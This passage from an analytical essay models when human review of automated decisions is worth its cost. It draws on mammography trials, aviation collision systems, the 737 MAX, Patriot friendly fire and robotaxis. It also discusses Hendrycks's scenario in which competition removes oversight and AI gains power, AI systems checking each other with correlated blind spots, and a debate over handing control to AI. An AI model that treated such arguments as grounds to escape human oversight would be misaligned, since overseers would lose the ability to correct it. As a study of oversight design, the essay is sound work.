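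The core model's most important assumption for consequential decisions is that B is the same for every task, from correcting spelling to ending a family's insurance. The four zones therefore cannot show whether high stakes keep people involved in a decision. Catalini and colleagues address this later in the paper, in what they describe as a sketch awaiting full formal treatment. In that sketch, a firm spends more on checking until another dollar prevents only a dollar of the losses that the firm itself must pay for.

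On this account, unverified deployment is rational for a firm when the machine is cheaper than a person and the checks cost more than the firm would lose from the failures they prevent. In the basic rule, the second condition means that c exceeds p × d × L, where L counts only the firm's own loss. If an error causes $100,000 in damage, the original $50 review prevents an average loss of $500. A firm that pays less than a tenth of the damage therefore saves money by skipping the review.

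This condition also shows how review could survive. Liability law can raise the share of the loss that a firm pays, and insurers can demand checks before they cover the rest. Catalini and colleagues expect some firms to compete by guaranteeing their machines' results, which would make checking a source of profit. They also predict that experts will keep checking work in fields such as healthcare, finance and defence, where failure causes large losses for whoever deploys the machine. This prediction is closer to Narayanan and Kapoor's view than the name "runaway risk zone" suggests.

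### Letting AI do the checking

If human checks are too expensive, AI might make them cheaper. In *The Checking Problem*, Ahuja (2026) tested four AI models on six kinds of financial document work and calculated what share of the output a person would still have to check. The share was 100% when the AI gave no indication of its confidence. It fell to 49% when the AI cited a source and stated its confidence for each item, and the remaining errors stayed within a 1% limit in 17 of 20 set-ups. Having the AI also check its own work reduced the share to 44%, but the errors stayed within the limit in only 16 of 20 set-ups.

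Halving the cost of review only halves the threshold, whereas the fall in the machine's error rate raised it a hundredfold in the worked example. The method also relies on the AI being less confident when it is more likely to be wrong. When Ahuja tested summaries of real company filings, the AI's stated confidence was almost useless for telling right answers from wrong ones.

Firms could go further and let one AI check another without a person. Catalini and colleagues expect this to be tempting, because the cost falls as computing power grows, and dangerous, because similar systems tend to miss the same errors. They assume this effect is large and do not estimate it. Where an easy and decisive test exists, as with a mathematical proof, it matters little whether a person or an AI does the checking. Elsewhere, an AI checker may be a useful safeguard and may even catch more than a tired person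 would, but a firm that adopts one to save money has still replaced human review, as the cost-pressure argument predicts.

### Competition between firms

A firm might judge that review is worth its cost and still lose business to a rival that skips it. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) describes a scenario in which people check an AI's work carefully at first, but after months or years without a correction, "oversight will be removed in the name of efficiency". Firms then give the AI vaguer goals and more power, including access to bank accounts and authority to hire and fire. Companies and countries that hold back lose ground to rivals. Hendrycks thinks humanity could lose control of its future this way, a fear related to what others call gradual disempowerment.

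Competition might reward a firm for skipping review even when review saves money on average. Suppose two firms each make 1,000 decisions a year, with $2 million at stake in each, and their machines err in 0.01% of cases. One firm spends $50,000 a year on reviews that catch half of the errors. Including that expense, it loses an average of $150,000 a year, while its rival, which reviews nothing, loses $200,000. Yet the rival has a 90% chance of going one year without an error and a 61% chance of going five. Until an error occurs, the rival has lower costs and can charge lower prices, so the firm that pays for review may close first.

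Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that reckless firms do worse in the market can therefore hold where failures are frequent and visible, but it may not hold where they are rare, because a clean record then proves little. For a $10 million decision, the $50 review is worth dropping only if the machine errs less than once in 100,000 cases, and by Lonkar's formula, showing that would take about 300,000 error-free cases. Few firms make that many decisions of that size, so a manager who drops the review after a few years without failures doesn't know whether the error rate is low enough to justify it.

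Hendrycks calls his account a fictional and speculative scenario, and he does not measure how often competition has removed a reviewer. The pressure can also arise without competition. HMRC has no rivals, but it still moved its skilled check to the end of the process when staff were short. Between countries, the pressure may come from fear more than from cost. In a model by Catalini and colleagues, two states that each want to be ahead of the other both skimp on safety as long as safety slows them down.

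A firm that loses control of its own decisions harms itself, so its owners have a reason to stop before it goes too far, but they must notice the problem in time. Catalini and colleagues give the example of Zillow Offers, a business that used an algorithm to price the houses it bought. The algorithm systematically overvalued them as the market shifted, and the business collapsed in 2021. Zillow bore the losses itself, yet they still built up before it acted.

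## The case that review should end where machines make fewer errors

Removing a reviewer can make a high-stakes decision safer, though people who expect cost pressure to remove reviewers usually see this as a danger. When a machine rarely errs, a reviewer has few mistakes to correct and many correct decisions they could wrongly overturn.

### When a reviewer does more harm than good

To add the reviewer's own mistakes to the basic rule, let f be the share of the machine's correct decisions that the reviewer wrongly overturns, and suppose that each of these costs L, the same as an error by the machine. The net gain from reviewing one decision is then

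(p × d − (1 − p) × f) × L − c.

Suppose the machine is wrong in 0.01% of cases, and the reviewer corrects half of its errors but wrongly overturns 0.1% of its correct decisions. In a million decisions, the machine makes 100 errors. The reviewer corrects 50 of them and adds about 1,000 new ones, so the number of wrong decisions rises from 100 to about 1,050.

The bracket in the formula is negative here, so review does more harm as the stakes rise. Under the basic rule, high stakes were the best reason to keep a reviewer. When a wrong decision costs $10,000, review adds an average loss of $9.50 per decision, on top of the reviewer's pay. When a wrong decision costs $10 million, review adds about $9,500.

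Even a free review reduces errors only if f, the share of correct decisions that the reviewer wrongly overturns, is below p × d / (1 − p), where p is the machine's error rate and d is the share of its errors that the reviewer catches. For a reviewer who catches half of the errors, this limit falls from about 1 in 200 correct decisions in the original worked example to about 1 in 20,000 when the machine errs in 0.01% of cases. Reviewers may overturn fewer decisions as they come to trust a machine, but if they overturn almost nothing, they also correct few errors, and the organisation pays them for little benefit.

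The formula assumes both kinds of mistake do equal harm, which is often false. Bernstein, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation*, used 114,229 past mammograms (breast X-rays) to simulate letting AI clear low-risk scans without a radiologist. At one setting, the AI would have cleared 85,220 scans, including 223 from women who had cancer. Radiologists reading without the AI had called back 141 of those 223 women for more tests. They had also called back women without cancer after 5,803 of the scans.

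A needless recall leads to stressful tests, while a missed cancer can kill. Leaving aside the radiologists' time, these readings did more good than harm if missing a cancer is more than about 41 times as bad as a needless recall (5,803 / 141), and many patients would probably say that it is.

At a more cautious setting, the AI cleared only the 36% of scans with the lowest risk, and the figure of 41 rose to 81. Cancer was less than half as common among these scans, but radiologists still recalled about 6% of the women without it, compared with 7% before. The argument against review depends on this pattern, in which p falls much faster than f.

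### Whether people improve on a better machine

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. It reports differences as Hedges' g, roughly the gap between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.23).

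Adding a person made the results worse than the AI's alone when the AI was better at the task (g = −0.54), but when people were better, the combination did better than either alone (g = 0.46). In over 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, which is close to review.

One set of experiments used the same set-up for different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and people with the AI 69%, so people who saw the AI's answers must have overruled it more often when it was right than when it was wrong. In classifying pictures of birds, the AI was again right 73% of the time, but people scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI, so they must have corrected at least 17 of every 27 of the AI's errors. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust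 the AI.

The machine's error rate was the same in both tasks, so whether a person should review the work must also depend on the reviewer's skill. As AI improves, more tasks will resemble the hotel-review task, unless human reviewers have information that the AI lacks.

The average shortfall varied over time. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that it disappeared when Vaccaro and colleagues looked only at studies from 2022 and 2023. It returned in their update on generative AI, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), which covers 420 mostly newer papers. People with AI again beat people alone (g = 0.53) but fell short of the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.35). Only 171 of the 1,955 results allowed the second comparison, and the shortfall shrank to 0.20 without the outlying experiments. AI agents also did most of the finding and reading of papers, and the researchers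 made only small checks.

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a randomised trial in which doctors worked through written cases. They scored 74% without AI and 76% with GPT-4, a model that is now several generations old, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The doctors would have done much better by copying its answers, at least on written cases.

Reviewers can also fail to catch the machine's errors. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites an experiment in which radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from AI. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell from roughly 80% to between 20% and 45%. More experienced radiologists were misled less often, but they were still misled.

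In most of these experiments, the person and the AI each made the whole decision. In the 2026 update, combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, although this comparison cannot prove that dividing the work caused the improvement. An organisation might therefore get more from a reviewer by selecting cases for them to check than by having them check everything.

### One radiologist instead of two

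Breast screening offers a large test of this approach. European programmes usually have two radiologists read every mammogram. Researchers in Sweden randomly assigned 105,934 women to this double reading or to screening with AI. In the AI group, software scored each scan for risk and showed radiologists any suspicious areas. One radiologist read each low-risk scan, and two read each high-risk scan.

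Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) reported in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected* that screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it, with no significant rise in false alarms. The AI group needed 61,248 readings, 44% fewer than the 109,692 in the other group.

Finding more cancers is not always a benefit, because some would never have caused harm. A stricter test is the rate of interval cancers, those diagnosed between screening rounds. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. This 12% reduction could easily be due to chance, but the result ruled out an increase of more than 20% with AI, the margin set in advance. Screening caught 80.5% of cancers with AI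 and 73.8% without it, and correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women in both groups.

The trial did not remove human review. About 90% of scans in the AI group went to a single radiologist, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, and the group averaged 1.15 readings per woman, compared with 2.07 in the other group. Gommers said in ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) that the study does not support replacing professionals, since at least one radiologist still has to read each scan. The trial also cannot show that the second radiologist was doing harm, because the AI group had AI help as well as fewer readers. The trial used one AI system in one country, with fairly experienced radiologists.

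*AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (2026) describes a Spanish trial that applied two methods to the scans of 31,301 women. One was ordinary double reading. In the other, the AI cleared low-risk scans by itself, and two radiologists read the rest with its support. The AI method cut the radiologists' workload by 64% and raised detection from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women. All the cancers it found were in scans that radiologists read, because it treated the others as normal. It also recalled 15% more women, and so failed the trial's test on recalls. Every scan also had an ordinary double reading, so no woman had to rely on the AI alone.

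Removing the last radiologist from every scan has less support. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* describes another trial, ScreenTrustCAD, in which AI alone found 98% as many cancers as two radiologists, and one radiologist with AI found 104% as many. The margins of error overlap, but these figures suggest that the last radiologist still helps find cancers, so the case for removing that radiologist would be more about cost than safety.

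### What average accuracy leaves out

A machine can make fewer errors than people and still do more damage. Suppose people make 1,000 errors in a million decisions and each error costs $10,000, for a total of $10 million. A machine makes only 100 errors in the same decisions, but two of them cost $10 million each and the rest cost $10,000 each, for a total of about $21 million. Discussing their own results, Vaccaro and colleagues say that in settings such as radiology and bail, it may be right to keep people involved even if AI is more accurate on average, provided that people reduce the number of rare but very harmful errors.

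Whether people can do this depends on the kind of error. Sánchez suggests that a doctor can recognise advice that plainly doesn't fit the patient in front of them, but may not notice that a system has become less reliable across thousands of patients. This suggests telling reviewers to overturn only obvious errors. In the first example, such a reviewer might catch 20% of the errors and wrongly overturn only 0.001% of correct decisions. Reviewing a $10 million decision would save $100 on average, twice what the review costs.

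A single fault can also affect many decisions at once, as in the earlier example of the thousand payments. Different radiologists tend to miss different cancers, but a faulty update could make software miss the same kind of tumour in every hospital that uses it.

People can watch for such a failure without reviewing every decision. Suppose they check 200 decisions a day after the fact and catch half of the errors. At an error rate of 0.01%, they would find about one error every 100 days. If an update raised the rate to 5%, they would find about five on the first day. Checkers who only report errors cannot make a correct decision wrong, so f no longer matters. But their checks, like other monitoring, come too late to correct irreversible decisions. A second AI may be a poor substitute for these checkers, even if another company made it. Vaccaro and colleagues had one company's model audit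 another's work for their 2026 update, and they warn that models from different families may still make similar errors.

Another objection is that some decisions may need a person who can explain them and answer for them, even if the machine never makes a serious mistake. Sánchez notes that when a doctor makes a diagnosis without AI, that doctor is responsible for it, whereas with AI the responsibility is spread among the developer, the hospital and the user. The law could settle who pays by making the hospital liable for its software, without requiring a doctor to review each case. But liability rules would not satisfy someone who thinks that only a person should send them to prison, whatever the error rates.

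### Completing a task and governing society

In November 2026 the heads of several AI companies argued publicly about how far people should go in handing decisions to AI. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported for Axios that some employees of Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, think people should in many cases hand authority to superintelligent AI. On this view, once AI can prevent disasters better than any person, refusing to hand over control is irrational or even unethical. Supporters cite self-driving cars, arguing that if statistics show the cars are safer than human drivers, people should drive far less, if at all.

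Mills cited an interview in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said of life-critical cases that "we really want to turn it over" to AI. Amodei had also said there would be many cases in which people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, objected to any "handover" of society to AI. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he wanted people to have agency over the future.

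Amodei replied that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He said the Axios report had confused letting AI govern society with letting it complete a particular task (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). He opposes government by AI even if it would be more efficient, and compared the question to old arguments about autocracy. But he said giving AI more autonomy in tasks such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug was often "clearly desirable" and would save many lives (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*). He accused rivals of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products. Axios stood by its report, and *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) noted that he had not addressed his earlier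 remarks.

Amodei's distinction fits the formula well. Almost everyone agrees that a crash is an error, and researchers can compare crash rates for people and machines. In government, people disagree about which decisions are errors, so nobody can measure p in a way that all sides would accept. A lower error rate is therefore a poor argument for letting machines set a government's budget, although it is a good one for letting them drive.

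Many consequential decisions have features of both. Whether DiJuana Davis qualified for Medicaid had a correct answer under the rules, but deciding it was also a use of state power against a family. A more accurate system would have been less likely to cut her off, but accuracy does not settle whether a state should be able to end a family's insurance without any official looking at the case.

Amodei also makes an exception for AI that develops the next generation of AI. He wants people to supervise this work because AI's abilities could otherwise grow faster than people can control. The pressure to delegate it is already strong. According to The Straits Times, Anthropic said that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code in September. Even if AI made fewer errors than people at this task, a single error could leave people unable to correct later ones.

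## Decisions that must be made faster than a person can check

A reviewer who never overturns a correct decision can still do harm by taking too long. If a fighter pilot passes out in a dive, the jet may hit the ground before anyone can approve the manoeuvre that would save it. Engineers have therefore given some machines override authority, the power to act against the human operator or in the operator's place. Several of these machines make life-or-death decisions, so they are a hard test for the view that high stakes keep people in control.

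### When waiting costs more than checking saves

The basic rule assumes that a decision loses nothing by waiting for a reviewer. To add the cost of delay, let k be the average loss from waiting, as a share of the stakes, L. The net gain from review is then

(p × d − k) × L − c,

where p × d is, as before, the chance that the machine errs and the reviewer catches it. As long as k is smaller than p × d, the review threshold is c / (p × d − k). In the original worked example, a review costs $50 and p × d is 0.5%, so even a small loss from waiting raises the threshold sharply.

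| Share of the stakes lost by waiting (k) | Review threshold |
|---|---|
| 0 | $10,000 |
| 0.4% | $50,000 |
| 0.49% | $500,000 |
| 0.5% or more | None: review never pays |

Once k exceeds p × d, the net loss from review grows with the stakes. If k is 1% and p × d is 0.5%, reviewing a $10 million decision prevents an average loss of $50,000 but causes one of $100,000. For a $100 million decision, review prevents an average loss of $500,000 but causes one of $1 million.

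The formula also sets a time limit on review. Suppose waiting causes a steady loss until, after some period, everything at stake is gone. Even a free review is then worthwhile only if it takes less than a fraction p × d of that period. In the example, the limit is 3.6 hours if everything is lost after 30 days, but only 0.3 seconds if everything is lost after a minute.

Sometimes acting late does far more harm than acting wrongly. In that case k can be above 1, and when it is, even a perfect reviewer doesn't justify the wait, because p × d is at most 1.

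Baum and Laux's switch, which lets the machine act unless a person stops it, makes k zero. But a person with only a few seconds to notice and stop a wrong action will catch fewer errors, so d falls.

### A jet that pulls itself up

Flying an undamaged aircraft into the ground is the leading cause of death among F-16 pilots, according to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*. High g-forces can make a pilot pass out, and a pilot who is concentrating on a target may not notice the ground approaching. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) compares the jet's projected path with a stored map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent, it rolls the jet upright, pulls it up and then returns control to the pilot. The pilot does not have to do anything, although, according to Defence Blog, the pilot can override the system.

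The US Air Force began adding an automatic ground collision avoidance system to its F-16s in September 2014. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, it saved two pilots within four months, while two other F-16 pilots died in ground collisions that November and December. Popular Science described two later cases, about six months apart, in which pilots passed out over Nevada and the system took over in time. Lockheed Martin, which makes the F-16, credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 jets. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* attributes 75% of F-16 deaths to ground collisions and says the system can prevent 98% of these crashes. If both figures are right, the system could prevent nearly three quarters of all F-16 deaths.

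An unconscious pilot cannot review anything. Even when the pilot is awake, a late pull-up kills the pilot, while a needless one spoils a manoeuvre, which could be dangerous in combat but usually is not. So k is far above 1 when measured against the harm from a needless pull-up. The stakes were the reason for giving this decision to a machine rather than leaving it to the pilot.

### Two opposite instructions over Überlingen

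Airliners carry a traffic collision avoidance system, or TCAS, which warns the crew when another aircraft comes dangerously close. If both aircraft have TCAS, the two units coordinate by radio, so one crew hears a command to climb and the other a command to descend. The pilots normally fly the manoeuvre themselves. Air traffic controllers also tell pilots to climb or descend, and in 2002 international rules did not make clear whether a crew should obey TCAS or the controller if their instructions conflicted.

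On July 1, 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner and a DHL cargo jet were converging at the same height near Überlingen, in southern Germany. The controller, from the Swiss air traffic service Skyguide, was covering two workstations while a colleague rested, and he noticed the danger late. AIN's *German collision was the first of the TCAS era* (2008) recounts that the Tupolev's onboard collision-avoidance system, TCAS, told the crew to climb at almost the same moment that the controller told them to descend. He repeated his order 14 seconds later, and they followed it. The DHL crew also descended, as their own TCAS had instructed, and the aircraft collided about half a minute later. The FAA's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200* lists 69 deaths on the airliner and two on the cargo jet.

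Germany's accident investigators, the BFU, concluded in *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) that the aircraft would not have collided if both crews had obeyed TCAS. According to FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*, they also criticised Skyguide's training and safety management, and the ambiguous international rules. MiGFlug's *Überlingen* notes that a pilots' guide had called TCAS a "back-up" to air traffic control. A crew could therefore reasonably have obeyed the controller over TCAS.

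The controller was trying to prevent a crash, but he could not see the TCAS commands on his screen. In effect he overturned a machine's correct decision, the error that the previous section called f. A TCAS command is also unusually hard for a pilot to check. A command to climb, for example, is safe only if the other aircraft descends, and the pilot has no time to find out whether it will. According to FlightGlobal, the BFU observed that the system's design therefore allows only one response to a command, which is to follow it.

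In November 2003 the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency that sets standards for air travel, ruled that pilots must follow a command from TCAS, the onboard collision-avoidance system, over a controller's instruction. Japan had asked for the same change after two of its airliners nearly collided in 2001, and the ruling came after a collision in 2002 killed 71 people. Regulators had good evidence for reducing human discretion at the moment when the most lives depend on the decision.

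### The system that Boeing left out of the manual

The 737 MAX is an example of the opposite mistake, trusting a machine too much. Boeing gave this version of its 737 larger engines, mounted further forward, which tended to push the nose up in some manoeuvres. To make the MAX handle like earlier 737s, Boeing added software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), which tilted part of the tail to push the nose down. MCAS relied on one sensor that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If that sensor was stuck on a high reading, MCAS could push the nose down repeatedly.

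This happened on Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018 and on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people.

Pilots could stop MCAS by countering it with switches on the control column and then cutting power to the motor that moved the tail. One crew did this and landed safely when the Lion Air jet developed the fault the day before it crashed. But Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and the crew of Flight 610 did not work out what was happening. By the time of the Ethiopian crash, Boeing had told airlines about the cut-off procedure. The Ethiopian crew used it, but they were flying too fast to move the tail with the hand wheel. They apparently turned the motor back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

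Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would respond to such a fault within about four seconds. In 2020, the US House transportation committee found that, years before the crashes, a Boeing test pilot had taken more than 10 seconds to respond in a simulator and had judged the result catastrophic. In Baum and Laux's terms, Boeing had designed a switch and overestimated d.

Money was part of the reason, because airlines wanted their 737 pilots to fly the MAX after a short computer course, without expensive simulator training. The House committee found that Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a $1 million discount per aircraft if regulators required simulator training. MCAS, a new system that could move the tail by itself, might have led regulators to require it. In 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS and agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to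 settle a criminal charge.

Boeing kept two pilots in every cockpit but saved money by limiting what they knew, which made them worse at catching the machine's errors. Boeing was not short of time when it made this choice. The pilots had only seconds because of a fault that Boeing could have guarded against years earlier.

The prospect of large losses did not prevent this, even though Boeing eventually bore many of them. The grounding of the MAX cost it more than $20 billion. At an illustrative saving of $300 million, avoiding simulator training was worth it only if it raised the chance of a $20 billion disaster by less than 1.5 percentage points. Anyone at Boeing who thought a disaster almost impossible would have thought the saving worth the risk.

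The FAA let the MAX fly again in November 2020 after Boeing changed the software. MCAS now compares readings from two sensors, acts only once each time the angle of attack becomes too high, and cannot push the nose down harder than a pilot can pull it up. The FAA also required the simulator training that Boeing had tried to avoid.

### Patriot batteries in Iraq

The Patriot is a US air-defence system that shoots down missiles and aircraft. Its computers classify whatever the radar detects and show the results as icons on the crew's screen, according to MIT Technology Review. The system also sends aircraft a coded signal that friendly ones should answer. The crew can approve each launch or set the battery to fire automatically.

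During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen. In March, a battery mistook a British Tornado for a missile aimed at its radar. The Tornado's identification equipment had failed, and the battery's crew had about a minute to decide. The Register (2004) quoted the British finding that the US troops were inexperienced and "heavily reliant on technology to make decisions". On April 2, two Patriot missiles killed Nathan White, a US Navy pilot. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, writes in *Army of None* (2018) that the crew had been ordered only to make their launchers ready. Because the battery was in automatic mode, the launchers fired once they were ready.

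There had been warning signs when Patriot crews' screens showed incoming missiles that did not exist or were really US aircraft, CBS News reported. In a third incident, a US fighter bombed the radar of a Patriot battery that was wrongly tracking it, according to Fox News.

A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the US defense secretary, found that the Patriot worked largely automatically and that its crews had learned to trust the software. Relying on the software makes sense in a heavy missile attack, when a crew could not consider each target. But the batteries appear to have shot down only nine Iraqi missiles during the invasion, while coalition aircraft made tens of thousands of flights. With so many flights, even a very small chance of misidentifying each aircraft was likely to lead to a mistake.

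The Army Research Laboratory put friendly fire at 18% of Patriot engagements, which matches two aircraft out of 11 targets. Suppose a pause before firing would have let crews catch half of these errors, saving one aircraft in 11 launches. If a missile that gets through does as much harm as shooting down a friendly aircraft, the pause would have been worthwhile if it let through fewer than one of the nine enemy missiles. If a missile does ten times as much harm, the limit falls to one in 90. Eleven launches are too few for a firm estimate, but they suggest that time pressure did not always justify firing without a second look, a practice that suited a heavy attack but was a poor choice when many friendly aircraft were flying.

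A longer pause would have helped only if crews could recognise a mistake. According to an Army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Patriot officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to track aircraft had atrophied. The wider difficulty of telling friend from foe was also well known, and the task force quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* was "puzzled" that it had never attracted enough support for a robust fix.

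The task force recommended giving operators more control, the opposite of what regulators did after Überlingen. The Army changed the Patriot's hardware, software and tactics.

### The US rule on autonomous weapons

The Pentagon first issued Directive 3000.09, the US policy on such weapons, in 2012 and last revised it in January 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The directive, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. It permits these weapons if their design allows "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve each attack. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reported that a defence official gave assurance that a human is always in the loop,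 which is more than the directive requires.

The directive normally requires three senior officials to approve an autonomous weapon before its formal development and again before its use. It exempts some operator-supervised weapons, including those that defend bases and crewed vehicles against attacks that are "time-critical" or numerous enough to overwhelm the defence. The deputy defense secretary can also waive the requirement for an urgent military need. These exceptions cover situations where k is likely to be highest.

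Under the exemption for defensive weapons, an operator must still be able to stop the weapon before it does unacceptable damage, and the ordinary rules on testing and training still apply. The exemption covers only weapons that attack "materiel", such as incoming missiles, and not people. But a rule based on the intended target cannot prevent a machine from misidentifying the target, as happened in 2003, when Patriot crews believed they were firing at missiles.

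In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, dated June 5, 2026, Donald Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered it to review the text every year because AI is changing so fast. The memorandum calls for weapons policy to respect the chain of command, but it does not require a person to approve each attack. Just Security described the update as still pending in late July, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published one by early December, three months after the deadline.

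Congress may write the present standard into law. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reported that the Senate Armed Services Committee had put the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" into its draft defence bill for 2027. That would make the standard harder for a president to drop, but it would not make it more precise.

In CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande argue that the directive should also cover software that chooses targets and assigns weapons to them. People still tend to apply its definition only to the drone or missile that strikes. If software picks the target and a simple drone only flies to it, a review of the drone would miss the important decision.

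### Limits that people set in advance

Defenders of the view that people stay in control can reply that these machines act only within limits set by people. Engineers decided when Auto GCAS may take over, regulators decided that pilots must obey TCAS, and officers decide when a Patriot battery may fire automatically. Narayanan and Kapoor rely on controls of this kind, and their essay excludes military AI anyway. Checking a rule in advance, rather than each decision, gives reviewers months to work, so k is zero, and lets one good correction protect every later flight.

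But people have to foresee the conditions in which the machine will work. Boeing's engineers did not allow for how a single faulty sensor could affect a crew that had never heard of MCAS. The Patriot's rules for recognising a missile were broad enough to include a Tornado jet. An error in a rule also affects every machine that follows it, which is why regulators had to ground the whole MAX fleet.

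People could also disengage most of these systems, with mixed results. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado could have held fire, but they had little reason to doubt the screen. The pilots of Flight 610 had a cut-off switch but did not know they needed it, and the Ethiopian pilots used theirs too late. At Überlingen, the crew's freedom to disregard the machine contributed to the crash. Auto GCAS has the best record of the four, and it depends least on its override because a wrong pull-up seldom does much damage. An override is far more necessary when a machine's wrong actions are lethal, but people then have less chance to use it.

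### Would free reviewers have made a difference?

Setting c, the cost of reviewers, to zero is one way to separate time pressure from wage pressure. If k is larger than p × d, review still does more harm than good because of the time it takes. If k is smaller, free review would be worthwhile, and any organisation that goes without it is probably saving money or misjudging the risk.

Human reviewers could not have helped an unconscious F-16 pilot, or two airliners half a minute from a collision, even if they had cost nothing. They might have helped the Patriot crews, but wages cannot explain why those crews checked so little, because the Army was already paying them and they made only about 11 launches. The four systems are good evidence that high stakes alone do not secure human review. But none of them replaced a paid reviewer, so they do little to show that organisations remove review to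 save on wages. MCAS comes closest to supporting the cost-pressure argument, because Boeing wanted to avoid the expense of training pilots. Time pressure also affects nuclear launch decisions, the approval of military targets and the automatic sale of a borrower's collateral when prices fall.

Cost pressure and time pressure are not fully independent, because spending on staff and training can give people more time to check. A second controller at his desk might have noticed the converging aircraft over Überlingen earlier, when there was still time to separate them without TCAS. Trained pilots recognise a fault sooner. An organisation that says its staff have no time to check may have chosen years earlier not to pay for the staff or training that would have made checking possible.

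In drone warfare, staffing needs and jamming both give armies a reason to automate strikes. Bondar and Mande estimate that a typical Ukrainian or Russian strike with one small drone takes three to six people, including a pilot, someone to watch the sensors and a commander who decides whether to attack. Drones now carry out about 80% of strike missions on both sides, so armies have a strong reason to use fewer people per strike. Jamming can also cut the link between a drone and its pilot, leaving nobody able to approve the attack. Bondar and Mande say no army has yet fielded a drone that can do everything from planning its route to choosing how to strike without a person, although Russia has come closest. Target-recognition software is already routine in Ukraine.

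## Taking the safety driver out of robotaxis

Patriot crews and F-16 pilots stayed on the payroll however many decisions were automated, but a robotaxi company can save wages by removing the human. While a company is developing a robotaxi, a taxi that drives itself, it pays a safety driver to sit at the wheel, watch the road and take over if the car makes a mistake. An ordinary taxi also needs one person at the wheel, so the company saves no wages until it removes the safety driver. After that, nobody in the car can correct an error that might kill someone.

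### What a safety driver can catch

In Baum and Laux's terms, a safety driver is a switch, because the car drives on unless the person steps in. The person may have only a second or two to step in, after hours of uneventful driving. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, warns in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that people supervising partly automated cars tire of the monotony and often trust the technology too much.

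An Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 as she pushed a bicycle across the road at night. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but its software never identified her as a pedestrian. The safety driver was looking at a phone. Uber had switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own software was driving, and some months earlier it had cut its test crews from two people to one. Uber's own choices therefore helped lower d, the share of errors that the reviewer catches.

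### What remote staff can do

Companies that remove the safety driver usually keep some people in an office to help the cars remotely. Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, runs the largest US robotaxi service. When one of its cars is in an unusual situation, it can contact a person for more information. The person helps the car interpret its surroundings, and the car continues to drive itself.

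Remote help suits decisions that can wait, such as whether a lane is closed. The car can stop until staff respond, which delays the trip by a few minutes. Remote staff cannot help in time when a child runs into the road. They also rely on the car to send a request, and a car whose software has misinterpreted the road, as Uber's had, may never send one.

Remote help is much cheaper than a safety driver. If a worker earns $30 an hour and each car averages 15 miles an hour, a worker in every car costs $2 a mile, while one worker looking after 20 cars costs 10 cents a mile. But many cars may need help at once. In December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights in San Francisco, and Waymo's cars sent so many requests for confirmation that some sat in the road waiting for an answer.

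Some companies may also let remote staff steer. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), the study behind the IIHS article, criticizes federal crash records for not separating remote driving from remote advice.

### From an empty seat to no steering wheel

Companies tend to remove the driver in steps. They test with someone at the wheel, then with the driver's seat empty, then with employees as passengers, and then with the public. Each step usually starts with a few cars in part of one city.

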